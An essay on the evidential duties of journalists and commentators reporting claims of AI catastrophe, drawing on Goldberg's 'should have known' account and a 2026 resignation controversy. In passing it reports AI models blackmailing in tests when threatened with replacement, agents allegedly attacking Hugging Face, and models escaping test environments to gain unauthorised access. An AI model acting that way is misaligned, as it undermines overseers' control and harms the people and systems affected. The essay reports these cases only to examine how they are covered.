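# What Journalists and Commentators Owe Their Audiences When They Report Claims of AI Catastrophe

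## Reporters, commentators and the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe

A catastrophe claim is a public claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could, or could not, cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The definition includes denials because someone who hears that there is nothing to fear is also taking another person's word for it.

Claims that AI could cause a catastrophe predate today's chatbots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued at book length that AI was dangerous in *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2023, leading figures in the field, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) article *Q&A* (2023), the signatories kept it that short because they did not necessarily agree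 on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The article also recorded the charge, repeated ever since, that industry leaders talk up the danger because it makes them sound all-powerful. Serazio (2026) made much the same charge in the *Fortune* piece *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

Few people can test claims of AI catastrophe for themselves. The most capable systems belong to companies, which decide who may examine them. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist and science communicator Davila Montenegro (2026) accepts that researchers inside the laboratories may see weaknesses that outsiders cannot inspect. Published research is easier to obtain but hard to read correctly. For example, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, publishes a figure called the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs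 for tasks at which an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of success. A newcomer could easily mistake it for the number of hours an AI can work reliably on its own. Reporters also cannot count the dead or visit the damage, as they can after a flood, because the predicted event has not happened, and there are no earlier human extinctions to study.

People also have little trust in those who know the systems best, which leaves them to rely on reporters and commentators. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

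Claims of AI catastrophe became a top news story in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, with a warning about AI. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) called it the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. On 14 September NBC's *Today* opened with the words "Doomsday warning!", and Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, called AI the consensus top story on that evening's American network newscasts. President Trump called the fears a hoax. Other writers soon criticised the coverage itself. At Fox News, Graham (2026), in *Networks embrace their latest form of panic*, complained of forecasts in place of facts, and Gainor (2026), in *The AI apocalypse is the media's latest scare campaign. Don't buy it*, compared the alarm to climate fears.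 Bode (2026) criticised the coverage from the opposite political direction in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. In Britain, Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, found remarkably little questioning of where the claims had come from. By the end of the month, 73 percent of adults in the Quinnipiac survey were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though the survey cannot show that the coverage caused their concern. Answers to a related question, whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life, had hardly changed since March.

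### Five kinds of catastrophe claim

Claims that AI could cause a catastrophe are of at least five kinds, and the evidence that could support or undermine them differs considerably from one kind to another. Critics and defenders of the coverage often argue as if there were a single claim that either has evidence or doesn't.

Some claims are about an incident, such as the claim that AI agents, acting independently, carried out a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face in July 2026. This is the most ordinary kind of claim for a reporter, because the incident either happened or it did not. The evidence can include server logs, the instructions the agents had received and the accounts of the companies on both sides. Claims about what the incident implies for humanity are much less ordinary. As Davila Montenegro points out, a major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and human extinction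 are different outcomes, and evidence that AI could contribute to the first does not establish the probability of the last.

A test result describes what a system did under conditions that researchers arranged. In June 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that AI models in simulated companies had resorted to blackmail under certain conditions, such as a threat to replace them. It tested 16 models in scenarios that deliberately restricted the harmless options. The relevant evidence is the design of the test, the records of what the models wrote, and whether another team gets the same result. Davila Montenegro sensibly concludes that a stress test of this sort can expose a dangerous mechanism without showing how often it would operate in everyday use.

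Insider accounts, such as Coxon's statement that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, carry weight because of where the speaker has worked. Colleagues and internal documents can confirm or contradict such an account, and it matters what the insider was in a position to see. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems do what people intend), soon replied that Coxon was correct. A second insider's agreement is good evidence that people at the company hold the belief, but weaker evidence that the belief is true, because the two may be reasoning from the same material.

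Some claims are forecasts, such as Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years is above 10 percent. A reporter can find out what event the number refers to and whether it came from a model with stated assumptions or from one person's judgment. The forecaster's record on nearer questions is also relevant, and surveys of researchers can show how common the opinion is. Waiting for the decade to end will reveal little about whose estimate was better. If one forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent, they expect humanity to survive with probabilities of 90 and 99.9 percent, so survival would favour the more optimistic forecaster by a factor of only about 1.1.

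The last kind is the general argument, which depends on no particular event, test or person. One example is the case that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evidence bears on such an argument through its premises, which concern whether AI systems will gain the necessary abilities, whether companies will deploy them, whether the safeguards will fail, and whether the result would kill everyone or do some lesser harm. Davila Montenegro asks for an argument for each of these steps and warns against simply multiplying guessed probabilities, since the uncertainties may be linked.

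Denials fall into the same kinds. One general argument is that AI must remain controllable because computing needs chips, electricity and cooling. That inference is weak, because harmful activity can run on existing equipment.

A single broadcast may move from one kind of claim to another. On *Today*, according to the text of Graham's column reposted by the radio station WFMD, the guest described the Hugging Face incident and the presenter then moved to "apocalyptic outcomes". Most of what a viewer would need to know is whether and how such an incident could lead to those outcomes.

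### Who is speaking

The people who pass these claims on work under different conditions. A news reporter can call the company, ask for the document and contact a second source, but may have only an hour to do it. Editors and headline writers work from what the reporter gives them, and many readers will see only their words. When The National put Coxon's warning in a headline, it kept the word "could", as Davila Montenegro asks editors to do. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) takes the other side of the argument, and the line beneath its headline states that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Supporting that claim would require going through a list of the predictions. The reader cannot tell from the page whether the columnist or an editor wrote the line.

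Columnists are free to give their own judgments, often about what others have reported. Much of an invited expert's persuasiveness comes from their title. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, appeared on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September, he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". By Ball's account in *Prospect*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could reply only with a stunned exclamation. A programme may also interview a fellow journalist as the expert, as *Today* did when Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* told its viewers to be extremely worried.

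Outside the newsroom, an independent newsletter writer such as Bode depends on subscriptions for income and may have no editor. A paid video maker may depend on advertising, a sponsor or an organisation with a position to promote, and viewers may not know which. A private poster shares articles or clips with their followers, who are usually but not always few. The September story began with posts on X.

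A commentator is someone who regularly interprets or judges a subject for the public, whether or not a media organization employs them. Columnists, newsletter writers and video makers are commentators, and so is an expert who regularly accepts invitations to comment, but someone who posts about AI twice a year is not.

### Amplifying and dismissing

Reporters and commentators amplify a claim when they carry it to a larger audience, whether or not they endorse it, and dismiss it when they tell an audience that it is not worth taking seriously. The New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman, a guest in WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, discussed competing narratives that maximise or minimise AI's power, both of which could lead people to misunderstand the technology. Amplifying or dismissing a claim can also go wrong simply because the speaker has not looked into the claim.

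On 15 September the ABC anchor David Muir told viewers that a former AI researcher had warned of a greater than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans in a decade". Ball credits the estimate to Hubinger, whom he describes as an Anthropic researcher, and reports it as the chance that AI *will* wipe humanity out. Coxon may have used the number too. A 10 percent chance that something could happen is a weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it will, and a producer can find out who said which without knowing anything about neural networks.

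Bode's dismissal has a similar fault. He wrote that Coxon and others had offered "zero evidence" that software was about to become "hyper-sentient" and kill everyone. The posts that Ball quotes accuse the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and report what the people building AI believe, but they do not mention sentience. Bode raises a fair question about the source, who by his count had been at Anthropic for four months. Still, a commentator who has not established what a person said may refute a different claim and leave readers thinking the matter is settled. Davila Montenegro considers it just as careless to call AI harmless because it lacks human feelings, since what a system does can be dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

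People also often dismiss warnings of AI catastrophe by questioning the speaker's motives or by calling the warning a distraction. Lennard (2026) makes the second complaint in her headline, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. A warning may well help to sell a product, or draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Both effects would be worth reporting, but they don't show whether the warning is correct.

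How things turn out is a poor guide to whether a speaker behaved well, because a careful reporter may pass on a false alarm and a columnist may be right without having read anything.

All these speakers offer their audience testimony. They say that something is so and invite the audience to believe it on their word. Most of what anyone knows about distant events comes this way. Testimony serves people well only if speakers usually have grounds for what they say, so it makes sense to speak of an evidential duty, a duty to gather, check or weigh evidence before saying something or letting others rely on it. Hardly anyone would hold a network anchor and a man who forwards a clip to his cousin to the same duty. No one can reasonably demand that a reporter prove AI will, or will not, end humanity, because nobody has that proof. But a speaker can often find out whether a quotation is accurate,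 what access the source had, how a test worked and what a probability refers to. How much of that may the audience expect each speaker to have checked?

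## When a journalist should have known

When people say "you should have known" to doctors, lawyers and others they rely on for information, they usually mean that they were counting on the other person to know, and think they had a right to. In *Should have known*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (2017) sets out when this complaint is correct. The account is about knowledge in general, but it is easy to apply to journalists, because what their readers believe depends so heavily on what journalists make the effort to find out.

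### Goldberg's conditions

On Goldberg's account, a person S should have known a proposition p when three conditions hold:

1. Someone else has, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what S knows or has looked into.
2. Meeting that expectation would require S to know p.
3. S does not know p.

Goldberg treats the definition as uncontroversial. The claim that needs defending is that all three conditions sometimes hold together, even when S's evidence at the time did not put S in a position to know p. Simion, in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, gives the example of a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers and has missed the widely available evidence that bacteria cause them. The doctor has read nothing that points to bacteria, but patients are entitled to expect a doctor to have read more.

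The patients themselves need not know about the bacteria. Goldberg explains in a note that people may simply expect S to have inquired responsibly, and the condition is met if responsible inquiry would have led S to p. Similarly, readers of a story about AI don't have to be able to list the facts that a good reporter would have found, and most couldn't.

Goldberg thinks legitimate expectations have two main sources. Role-based expectations come from a legitimate social practice, such as medicine, in which a person's role entitles others to expect things of them. Other expectations come from morality and the ordinary standards of good reasoning, which apply to people whatever their job.

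Both kinds are normative expectations, meaning they concern what someone is entitled to, not what is likely to happen. In Goldberg's example, a spectator can predict that a soccer player will run fast because most do, but no rule of soccer requires it. The difference matters for journalism because bad habits are predictable too. A reader who has seen a website publish rewritten company press releases for years will predict another, but may still be entitled to something better.

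### The reporter who did not open the report

Suppose an AI company announces that outside tests show its new model cannot escape human control. The announcement links to the testers' report. A technology reporter does not open the report and writes, in her own voice, that tests have shown the model cannot escape. On its second page, the testers explain that the company gave them only an earlier, weaker version of the model.

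The reporter does not know that the testers had the weaker version, but she would have known if she had read two pages of the report. Her readers seem entitled to expect that someone who tells them what a test showed has looked at the test, so she should have known which model the testers used. This is a modest expectation, since it doesn't require her to work out whether the new model could escape.

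The verdict would change if the details were slightly different. If the testers had mentioned the weaker version only in the file name of a data table, a reporter could have read the report responsibly and missed it. If the company had misled the testers themselves, reading the report would not have helped, and the complaint would need a different basis, such as that she should have questioned the company about its arrangements with the testers.

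The same reasoning applies to reporters who pass on alarming claims. A reporter who has not opened Anthropic's report on its blackmail tests, but writes that AI models blackmail people, should have known how far the researchers had narrowed the models' choices.

Suppose a man with no connection to journalism reads the company's announcement and tells his sister that tests have shown the model cannot escape. He hasn't opened the report either, and doesn't know that its claim is weaker. But he has no role that entitles her to expect him to have looked into the tests, so he doesn't meet Goldberg's first condition for that fact.

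The ordinary standards still apply to him. His sister can expect him to understand the announcement and not make anything up. If he tells her that independent scientists issued it, when the company's name was at the top of the page, he should have known better. He could also take on a stricter duty by making a promise. Matheson, in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, mentions a promise to look something up for a friend as one basis for a legitimate expectation. If the sister were deciding whether to take a job at the company, and her brother had promised to find out how the tests went, she could fairly complain that he never opened the report. People who address a large public but aren't journalists are a harder case and need separate treatment.

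### What the reporter's role entitles readers to

Why should a reporter's job create expectations that the brother's dinner conversation does not? As Habgood-Coote explains in a review of Goldberg's book *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, a practice can entitle people to expect something only if it is ongoing, has widely acknowledged standards, and raises no open questions about its propriety. It must also make people's beliefs more reliable, and be fair and moral.

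In *News Journalism and the Principles of Objectivity*, Jagannathan and Morse (2026) argue that news reporting is justified as a practice by two democratic goals, informing citizens about matters of public importance and holding people in authority to account. They trace the practice to the years around 1900, when American newspapers were breaking away from the political parties and had begun to expose corruption and exploitation in private business as well as in government. Both goals apply when a company gives an assurance that its product cannot cause a catastrophe. If reporters only relay the assurance, they tell citizens what the company would like them to believe and do not hold it to account.

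The reporter might answer that she stuck to the facts, since the company did make the announcement and cite the tests. But Jagannathan and Morse observe that many newsrooms expect good reporting to give "just the facts," without any particular interpretation. Reporters who are short of time then turn to official statements for facts that seem free of interpretation. The sociologist Mark Fishman described the result in one local newsroom: "Officials have and give the facts, reporters get them." The officials have already interpreted the events, however, so a reporter who copies their statements repeats their interpretation. Jagannathan and Morse give the example of early 2020, when American news media regularly repeated health officials' advice against wearing masks without examining it adequately. They are writing mainly about governments, but a company's announcement has the same appeal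 for a hurried reporter, and the company has a product to sell.

Defenders of objectivity disagree with Jagannathan and Morse on many points. The historian David Greenberg values a dry tone and a focus on verification as protection against bias. The philosopher Carrie Figdor wants every statement in an objective report to rest on evidence that anyone should accept. By either standard, the reporter should have read the report she cited. Someone who thinks her first duty is to democracy would expect the same, so this expectation does not depend on settling the argument about objectivity.

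Another challenge is that the practice may not deserve anyone's reliance at all. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) that mainstream news works mainly as propaganda for elites, because of advertisers, owners' profits and reporters' need to keep their sources friendly. Reporters who cover AI may well feel that last pressure, since a few companies control access to the most capable systems. If Herman and Chomsky were right about the whole practice, it would probably fail Goldberg's requirement that it make beliefs more reliable. Jagannathan and Morse share the worry about official sources but think Herman and Chomsky go too far. They cite research linking independent news outlets with less corruption, more competitive elections and higher turnout. This research covers local and national politics, so it does not establish that reporting on AI is any good,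 but it does support the claim that the practice can do what its defenders say it is for.

Reporters also have means that most of their readers lack. In *on objectivity*, an essay accompanying the article, Jagannathan says that the judgment journalists develop through practice and their resources for sustained investigation are indispensable. A reporter's employer pays her to spend the afternoon on the company's claim, and she can call the testers. Her readers have other jobs, and reporters exist partly so that not everyone has to read the report.

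Jagannathan and Morse use a debate over health care to describe a reporter's job. Reporters should scrutinise each side's factual claims, connect those claims to the values behind them, and identify private interests that may be influencing the argument, without campaigning for either policy. Applied to the AI company, this would entitle readers to learn what the tests covered and who paid for them, but not to a verdict on whether the company should exist.

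The expectation also applies to colleagues whose names may not appear on the story. Jagannathan and Morse count fact-checking, copyediting and headline writing as journalism, so an editor who adds the headline "Tests prove AI is safe" to a cautious article has the same duty to know what the tests proved. They exclude public statements that journalists make outside their professional competence, so a food critic who posts the company's claim from a personal account is in much the same position as the brother at dinner.

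### Whether the belief itself is defective

Everyone can agree that the reporter did her job badly, but philosophers disagree about whether she was also at fault for believing that the model could not escape.

Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at the time, however they got it. The reporter had the announcement, which cited outside tests, and perhaps the company had been truthful in the past. On that evidence, her belief may have been reasonable. An evidentialist can criticise her for not gathering more evidence without faulting how she responded to the evidence she had.

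Goldberg (2021), in *Normative expectations in epistemology*, thinks that explaining the matter away like this has more serious drawbacks than many philosophers realise, because expectations about what others know are so common. Matheson retells one of Goldberg's cases, in which a married couple, Jackie and Jill, keep a shopping list on the refrigerator. Jackie goes to the market without looking at it, believing that they need only apples, and comes home without milk. Jill criticises Jackie's belief as well as her conduct, because she thinks Jackie was careless and had no right to believe that they needed only apples.

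Goldberg explains this as normative defeat. A person's belief is unjustified if others are entitled to expect her to have evidence that would have undermined it, even if she never saw that evidence. The second page of the testers' report therefore defeats the reporter's justification, although the report is still unopened in her browser.

Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, shows how strange this is by restating it in terms of probability. Let E be the evidence the reporter has and E* the evidence she should have had. On Goldberg's principle, her belief p can be no more justified than the lower of two values, Pr(p | E) and Pr(p | E and E*). Suppose the announcement alone makes it 90 percent probable that the model cannot escape, and the announcement and report together make it 50 percent probable. The reporter's justification is capped at 50 percent before she reads the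 report. When she reads it, her justification ought to fall, but on this principle it has already fallen. Benton allows that Goldberg could specify how much justification she loses at each stage, or could refuse to describe justification in terms of probability.

An evidentialist may not need to be so lenient with the reporter. An experienced technology reporter knows that companies tend to leave caveats out of their announcements and that her readers expect her to look for them. That knowledge is part of her evidence, and it may already make "the model cannot escape" too strong a conclusion. Matheson accepts that this reply works in many cases, but not all. In another of Goldberg's cases, a lawyer named Minh has not checked for recent changes in an area of law that rarely changes, and a trusted colleague has wrongly assured him that there have been none. Minh's evidence supported his belief,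 but he still had a professional duty to check.

Matheson proposes that a belief can be justified in the evidentialist's sense yet lack what he calls robust justification, which also requires the person to have gathered the relevant evidence responsibly. On this view, Jackie's belief and the reporter's both fit the evidence but are still flawed. Matheson thinks this captures what is right in Goldberg's cases without implying that unread evidence can destroy a justification.

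One of Matheson's examples against normative defeat is Lenny, a lawyer who has not read up on the law in his clients' case. The clients dismiss him by telephone message, then rehire him before he has heard about any of it. If their expectations determine whether his belief about the case is justified, he regains his justification when they dismiss him and loses it when they rehire him, although nothing has changed in his mind. By the same reasoning, an editor could restore the reporter's justification for an hour by taking her off the AI beat without telling her.

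Edith, another of Matheson's characters, is a copy editor who has never seen a manuscript without mistakes. Without reading a new manuscript, she reports that it needs changes, but this one happens to be perfect. Matheson considers her belief reasonable and thinks she would probably be justified in telling a neighbour, who expects no professional care from her, that the manuscript has mistakes. Some critics of AI companies are in Edith's position. A columnist who has read twenty inflated safety reports has good grounds for thinking that the next one is inflated too. That may justify the columnist's private opinion, but it doesn't justify telling readers that the report is inflated, since they will assume that the columnist has read it.

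Matheson's proposal also covers the lucky reporter, whom normative defeat does not cover. Suppose the report had fully supported the company's announcement. The evidence the reporter neglected would then have strengthened her belief, so nothing would defeat it. But she would have been no more careful, so her belief would still lack robust justification, and readers who learned how she worked would have reason to trust her next story less.

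Benton adds that failing to know something one should have known does not always undermine the conclusions drawn from it. A teacher who miscounts the students in a class by one may still know that there are plenty of handouts, and a reporter who misstates the number of outside testers by one may still know that outsiders tested the model. An unchecked detail matters more when more of the story depends on it, so it matters a great deal which version of the model the testers had.

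Goldberg (2021) gives reasons for preferring normative defeat but does not claim to vindicate it, and in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* Goldberg (2024) calls it a minority view. He also argues there that the alternatives are fewer than they look. Many people feel that a person can lose knowledge because of contrary evidence they have not seen, and Goldberg argues that philosophers must either explain that feeling away or accept that such evidence removes knowledge by removing justification. Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, argue that some duties to gather evidence are about knowledge and belief, and are not merely practical or moral.

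Matheson's version seems safer for judging journalism, because it faults the careless reporter without requiring anyone to accept that a document she hasn't read can change the standing of her belief. Readers lose out on either view because, as Goldberg says in a passage Benton quotes, someone who lacks evidence they should have had exposes others to an added risk of falsehood in whatever they pass on.

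### When there was nothing to find

Another of Benton's objections bears directly on claims about human extinction. Many philosophers think people should assert only what they know, and listeners often hold them to it. Benton quotes J. L. Austin's example of a reproach, "But I took it you knew". It is natural to tell someone who confidently asserted a falsehood that they should have known. But nobody can know a falsehood, and there may have been no evidence for it that the speaker could collect. So the complaint can be fair even when there was no evidence to find.

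Goldberg accepts something close to this. One objection is that people can't be obliged to do what they are unable to do. Goldberg replies that the "should" here often reflects what others rightly expect, and sees no reason why those expectations must be limited to what the person could have done.

Suppose a presenter states as fact that AI will kill everyone by 2036, or a columnist states as fact that it never could. No research could have established either claim, but both journalists could have avoided the complaint by asserting less. An evidential duty may require journalists to find a fact that is available, but it also requires them not to claim one that nobody has. They can avoid making such a claim themselves by quoting someone else's forecast, though this brings its own problems.

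### Bad expectations and new ones

If other people's expectations determine what a reporter should have known, it matters whether those expectations are good, and Simion objects that they can be bad. Goldberg explains the norms of belief by the expectations people need to have of one another to share information and act together. Simion imagines a society that shares information about most things but has no practice of doing so about sexual assault. On Goldberg's account, its members would seem to have no duty to take a victim's word seriously. In a worse society, where the established practice is to distrust victims, people would expect one another to disbelieve them. Simion thinks it absurd that a society could weaken the standing of victims' testimony by becoming more sexist.

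The requirements that Habgood-Coote lists provide part of a reply. A practice of disbelieving victims is neither fair nor moral, so it cannot create a legitimate expectation. Goldberg can answer the case of the society with no practice at all by appealing to the moral and epistemic expectations that people have of one another outside any role. But if moral standards determine which social expectations count, then social expectations no longer explain the norms of belief by themselves, as Goldberg's book meant them to. Simion also considers and rejects the reply that Goldberg requires practices to be reliable. Abandoning a bad practice might do so much harm that keeping it would be rational, and Goldberg's account would then seem to endorse it.

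Journalism has milder versions of the same problem. Readers of a website for technology enthusiasts may expect its writers to be loyal to the industry, and subscribers to a newsletter about the dangers of AI may expect its writers to report in every issue that catastrophe is closer. These expectations are real, but they are not legitimate if the purpose of reporting is to inform citizens and hold the powerful to account, because loyalty to a conclusion gets in the way of both. For journalism, at least, the goals that Jagannathan and Morse identify provide a standard that does not depend on what a particular audience wants.

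A new beat may also lack settled expectations to appeal to. Goldberg's account works best where everyone acknowledges the standards. Habgood-Coote doubts that we can learn much from it about real practices, whose standards are often conflicting or vague, and gives public debate as one example. Reporting on AI catastrophe is another, because editors and readers have had little time to agree on whether a reporter should be able to judge the design of a safety test, or should ask an outside specialist to read every technical report before publication.

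Some expectations apply to AI coverage even before there is agreement on standards for it, because they apply to all reporting. Reporters are expected to read a document before describing its findings, and to find out who produced it. A reporter who had just moved from the health desk to the AI desk could not excuse her failure to open a report by saying that the standards for AI coverage were unsettled. She could fairly give that excuse for missing a subtle flaw in the testers' statistics, because how much technical understanding the beat demands is a separate question.

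Benton raises a related doubt about where any such standard comes from. He imagines a Professor X who always reviews papers for journals within a week. Editors come to expect this, but if she is late once, she has broken no rule and has only missed her own aim. Benton points out that a practice can have aims without having rules, so Goldberg needs to explain which practices create real obligations. News editors may likewise come to rely on a fast reporter, but nobody teaches reporters that they must match their fastest colleague. There is at least some evidence that reporting does have rules, since Jagannathan and Morse describe principles that journalism schools teach and news organisations promote, including a ban on claims made without evidence.

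### A defective belief, a professional failure and blame

A critic who says a journalist should have known may mean that the journalist's belief was defective, that the journalist fell short professionally, or that the journalist deserves blame, and any of these can be true without the others.

A belief can be flawed even if its holder has no professional duty to anyone. The brother at dinner may have wanted the company's claim to be true because he owns its shares, and ignored a friend who told him about the weaker model. In that case, he reasoned badly from the evidence he had.

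When a professional gets something wrong, it matters whether the fault lay in gathering evidence or in responding to it. Simion compares two detectives, Greg and Dave, sent to the same crime scene. Greg glances around lazily, finds nothing and does not conclude that the butler did it. Dave searches thoroughly and finds conclusive evidence against the butler, but the butler is a close friend and Dave does not conclude that he did it. Both have failed as detectives, but Dave has also refused to believe what his own evidence showed. Simion argues that an account based on social expectations is too coarse to distinguish the two. The reporter who never opened the report resembles Greg. Dave's counterparts would be a colleague who read about the weaker version but admired the company and went on believing that the tests had cleared the new model, and a colleague who was convinced of the danger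 and ignored a report that gave good reasons for calm. Advice to do more research would help only the reporter who never opened the report.

A journalist can also do the job well and end up with a false belief. If the testers had lied about which model they used, a journalist who read their report, questioned them and consulted an outside specialist could still have published something untrue. Her newspaper would owe readers a correction but would have no reason to discipline her.

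Goldberg insists that someone who should have known something is not necessarily to blame for not knowing it, and points to the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's distinction between reproaching people and holding them blameworthy. In the passage that Benton quotes, people who violate legitimate expectations are blameworthy unless they have an excuse. A reporter whose editor gave her ten minutes to file and refused her request for more has at least a partial excuse, though readers were still entitled to a story by someone who had read the report. A reporter who chose not to read the report because she feared it would ruin a good story has no excuse. Goldberg's notes mention a term for this kind of avoidance, "affected ignorance", which the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams applied to American slaveowners who, in her view, did not defend slavery in good faith.

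Sometimes no individual seems to be at fault. Goldberg gives the example of public bins that need emptying when no sanitation worker has seen them. He is tempted to say that the Sanitation Department should have known, but he leaves open how a group can know or fail to know something. Newsrooms divide up their work similarly. The reporter may assume that the fact-checker will open the report, the fact-checker may assume that the reporter already has, and the headline writer may see only the article. Readers can reasonably complain that the newspaper should have known, and its editors are the people who can decide who has to open the report next time.

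## Checking a claim about a catastrophe that has not happened

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the person making it. Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, the American journalists who wrote *The Elements of Journalism*, call their profession a "discipline of verification". Fairbank (2025) explains in *Should Science Journalists Know Science?* that they want reporters to find the truth about a fact as well as the fact itself. If a senator accuses a company of hiding a leak, the fact is that the senator made the accusation, and the truth about that fact is whether the company hid the leak. In its code of ethics, the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, similarly tells reporters to verify information before they release it and to use original sources where they can, and it does not accept speed as an excuse for errors.

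Fairbank, a philosopher and former magazine journalist, reduces all this to one rule, that journalists should report only information that they or a colleague have checked. Magazines with fact-checking departments follow it most fully. Once the reporter and editor have finished a story, a checker goes through it statement by statement, calls back the people the reporter interviewed, rereads the documents and rechecks the background of every judgment. Each fact needs one authoritative source or several independent, less authoritative ones. If the checker can't find them, the editors reword the statement, cut it, or tell readers that the evidence is thin.

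Whether a source has authority depends on the fact in question. Parents who refuse vaccines for their children, for instance, may be authorities on their own experiences but not on the science. The rule covers the facts behind opinions and the information inside quotations, so it applies to columnists and to reporters who only quote others. It also covers what readers will probably conclude from a story, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

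A forecast of catastrophe cannot pass this test, because no person or document is authoritative about an event that has not happened, and no number of people who expect it can substitute for a witness. A reporter can only present the forecast itself as a forecast and tell readers why nobody can confirm it.

A reporter can check much of what surrounds a forecast. They can find the original post, recording or transcript and see whether the person said what others report. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) tried to check a report that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called a warning about AI "outlandish". The blogger found no primary source and told readers so.

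A reporter can also establish where the source worked, for how long and on what, to work out what the source could have observed. Other people who were there may be able to confirm the account from their own knowledge. A forecaster's reasons usually include claims about the present, which a reporter can check. Earlier predictions with dates give some evidence of the forecaster's judgment. The people or companies the source accuses may be able to supply facts, and the reporter should tell readers if they don't answer.

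### What Jacob Coxon said about the companies

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how much of this checking reporters could do in a few days. On 8 September 2026 he posted seven messages on X, and by the next morning they had reached more than 100 million people. He wrote about how Anthropic and its rival OpenAI behave, what the people who work there believe, and what AI will do.

He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself. "Responsibly" is a judgment, so a checker would look for the facts behind it, such as a safety test that a company skipped or an objection that managers overruled.

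Axios asked Coxon the question the next day. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he was worried about the future because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". This is probably the most informative answer in the episode, because Coxon had the most reason to give a different one. It means that much of the complaint about Anthropic's conduct is a prediction.

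The answer does not contradict his posts. According to Stanciuc, Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure they were under, and he did not think private companies should decide alone whether to develop such systems. Someone can hold these views without having seen anyone break a rule. But readers who heard that a researcher had resigned over irresponsible conduct might well assume he had witnessed some. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, which usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing. Whether the word fits Coxon depends on what he saw.

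His answer also covers only Anthropic. Coxon had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI, but Mills reports no similar answer about that company. A reporter with one more question for him should probably have asked about OpenAI.

His time at Anthropic was easier to establish, but several accounts got it wrong or disagreed. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years doing research across both companies, and he told Mills that only four months were at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report on Fortune's website, correctly repeated that the three years covered both companies, but the headline above it said he quit in alarm at what he saw in three years "at the lab". Whoever wrote the headline should have got this right, because Axios had published the four-month figure the evening before and the AP's second paragraph mentioned both companies.

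Even the length of Coxon's stay at Anthropic, given as four months, is not quite settled. The blogger paddo accepts that figure but adds, citing the Daily Caller, that Coxon joined in July, and notes that some critics put his stay at six weeks. If he joined in July and left on 8 September, he was there for ten weeks at most. Mills got the four-month figure from Coxon himself, and Anthropic could easily have confirmed his starting date.

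Coxon's job matters as well as the dates. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from enormous quantities of text. This gave him a good view of how quickly the models were improving. He did not work on alignment, so he may have known less about how well the safety work was going.

Mills also asked Coxon about his finances. Anthropic employees don't own any of their shares until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left after four, so he said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. But he still had shares in OpenAI. Those might rise in value if frightening talk makes AI companies look powerful, and would probably fall if it leads governments to stop the companies' work. Readers therefore can't tell much about his motives from his finances, but they could only work that out because a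 reporter had asked about both companies.

The companies gave reporters little information. Neither company nor Coxon had replied to the AP when it published. According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Anthropic's statement does not rebut the charge, because a company could have better safeguards than its rivals and still be reckless. The AP found more useful information in the companies' earlier disclosures. That summer, both had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies also said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. These announcements show that the companies' controls had failed at least once, but not that anyone had knowingly put speed before safety.

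### What his colleagues believe

Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Beliefs are easier to check than forecasts because journalists can ask people what they believe, and in this case several people volunteered their views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Paddo reports that Samuel Marks and another Anthropic researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

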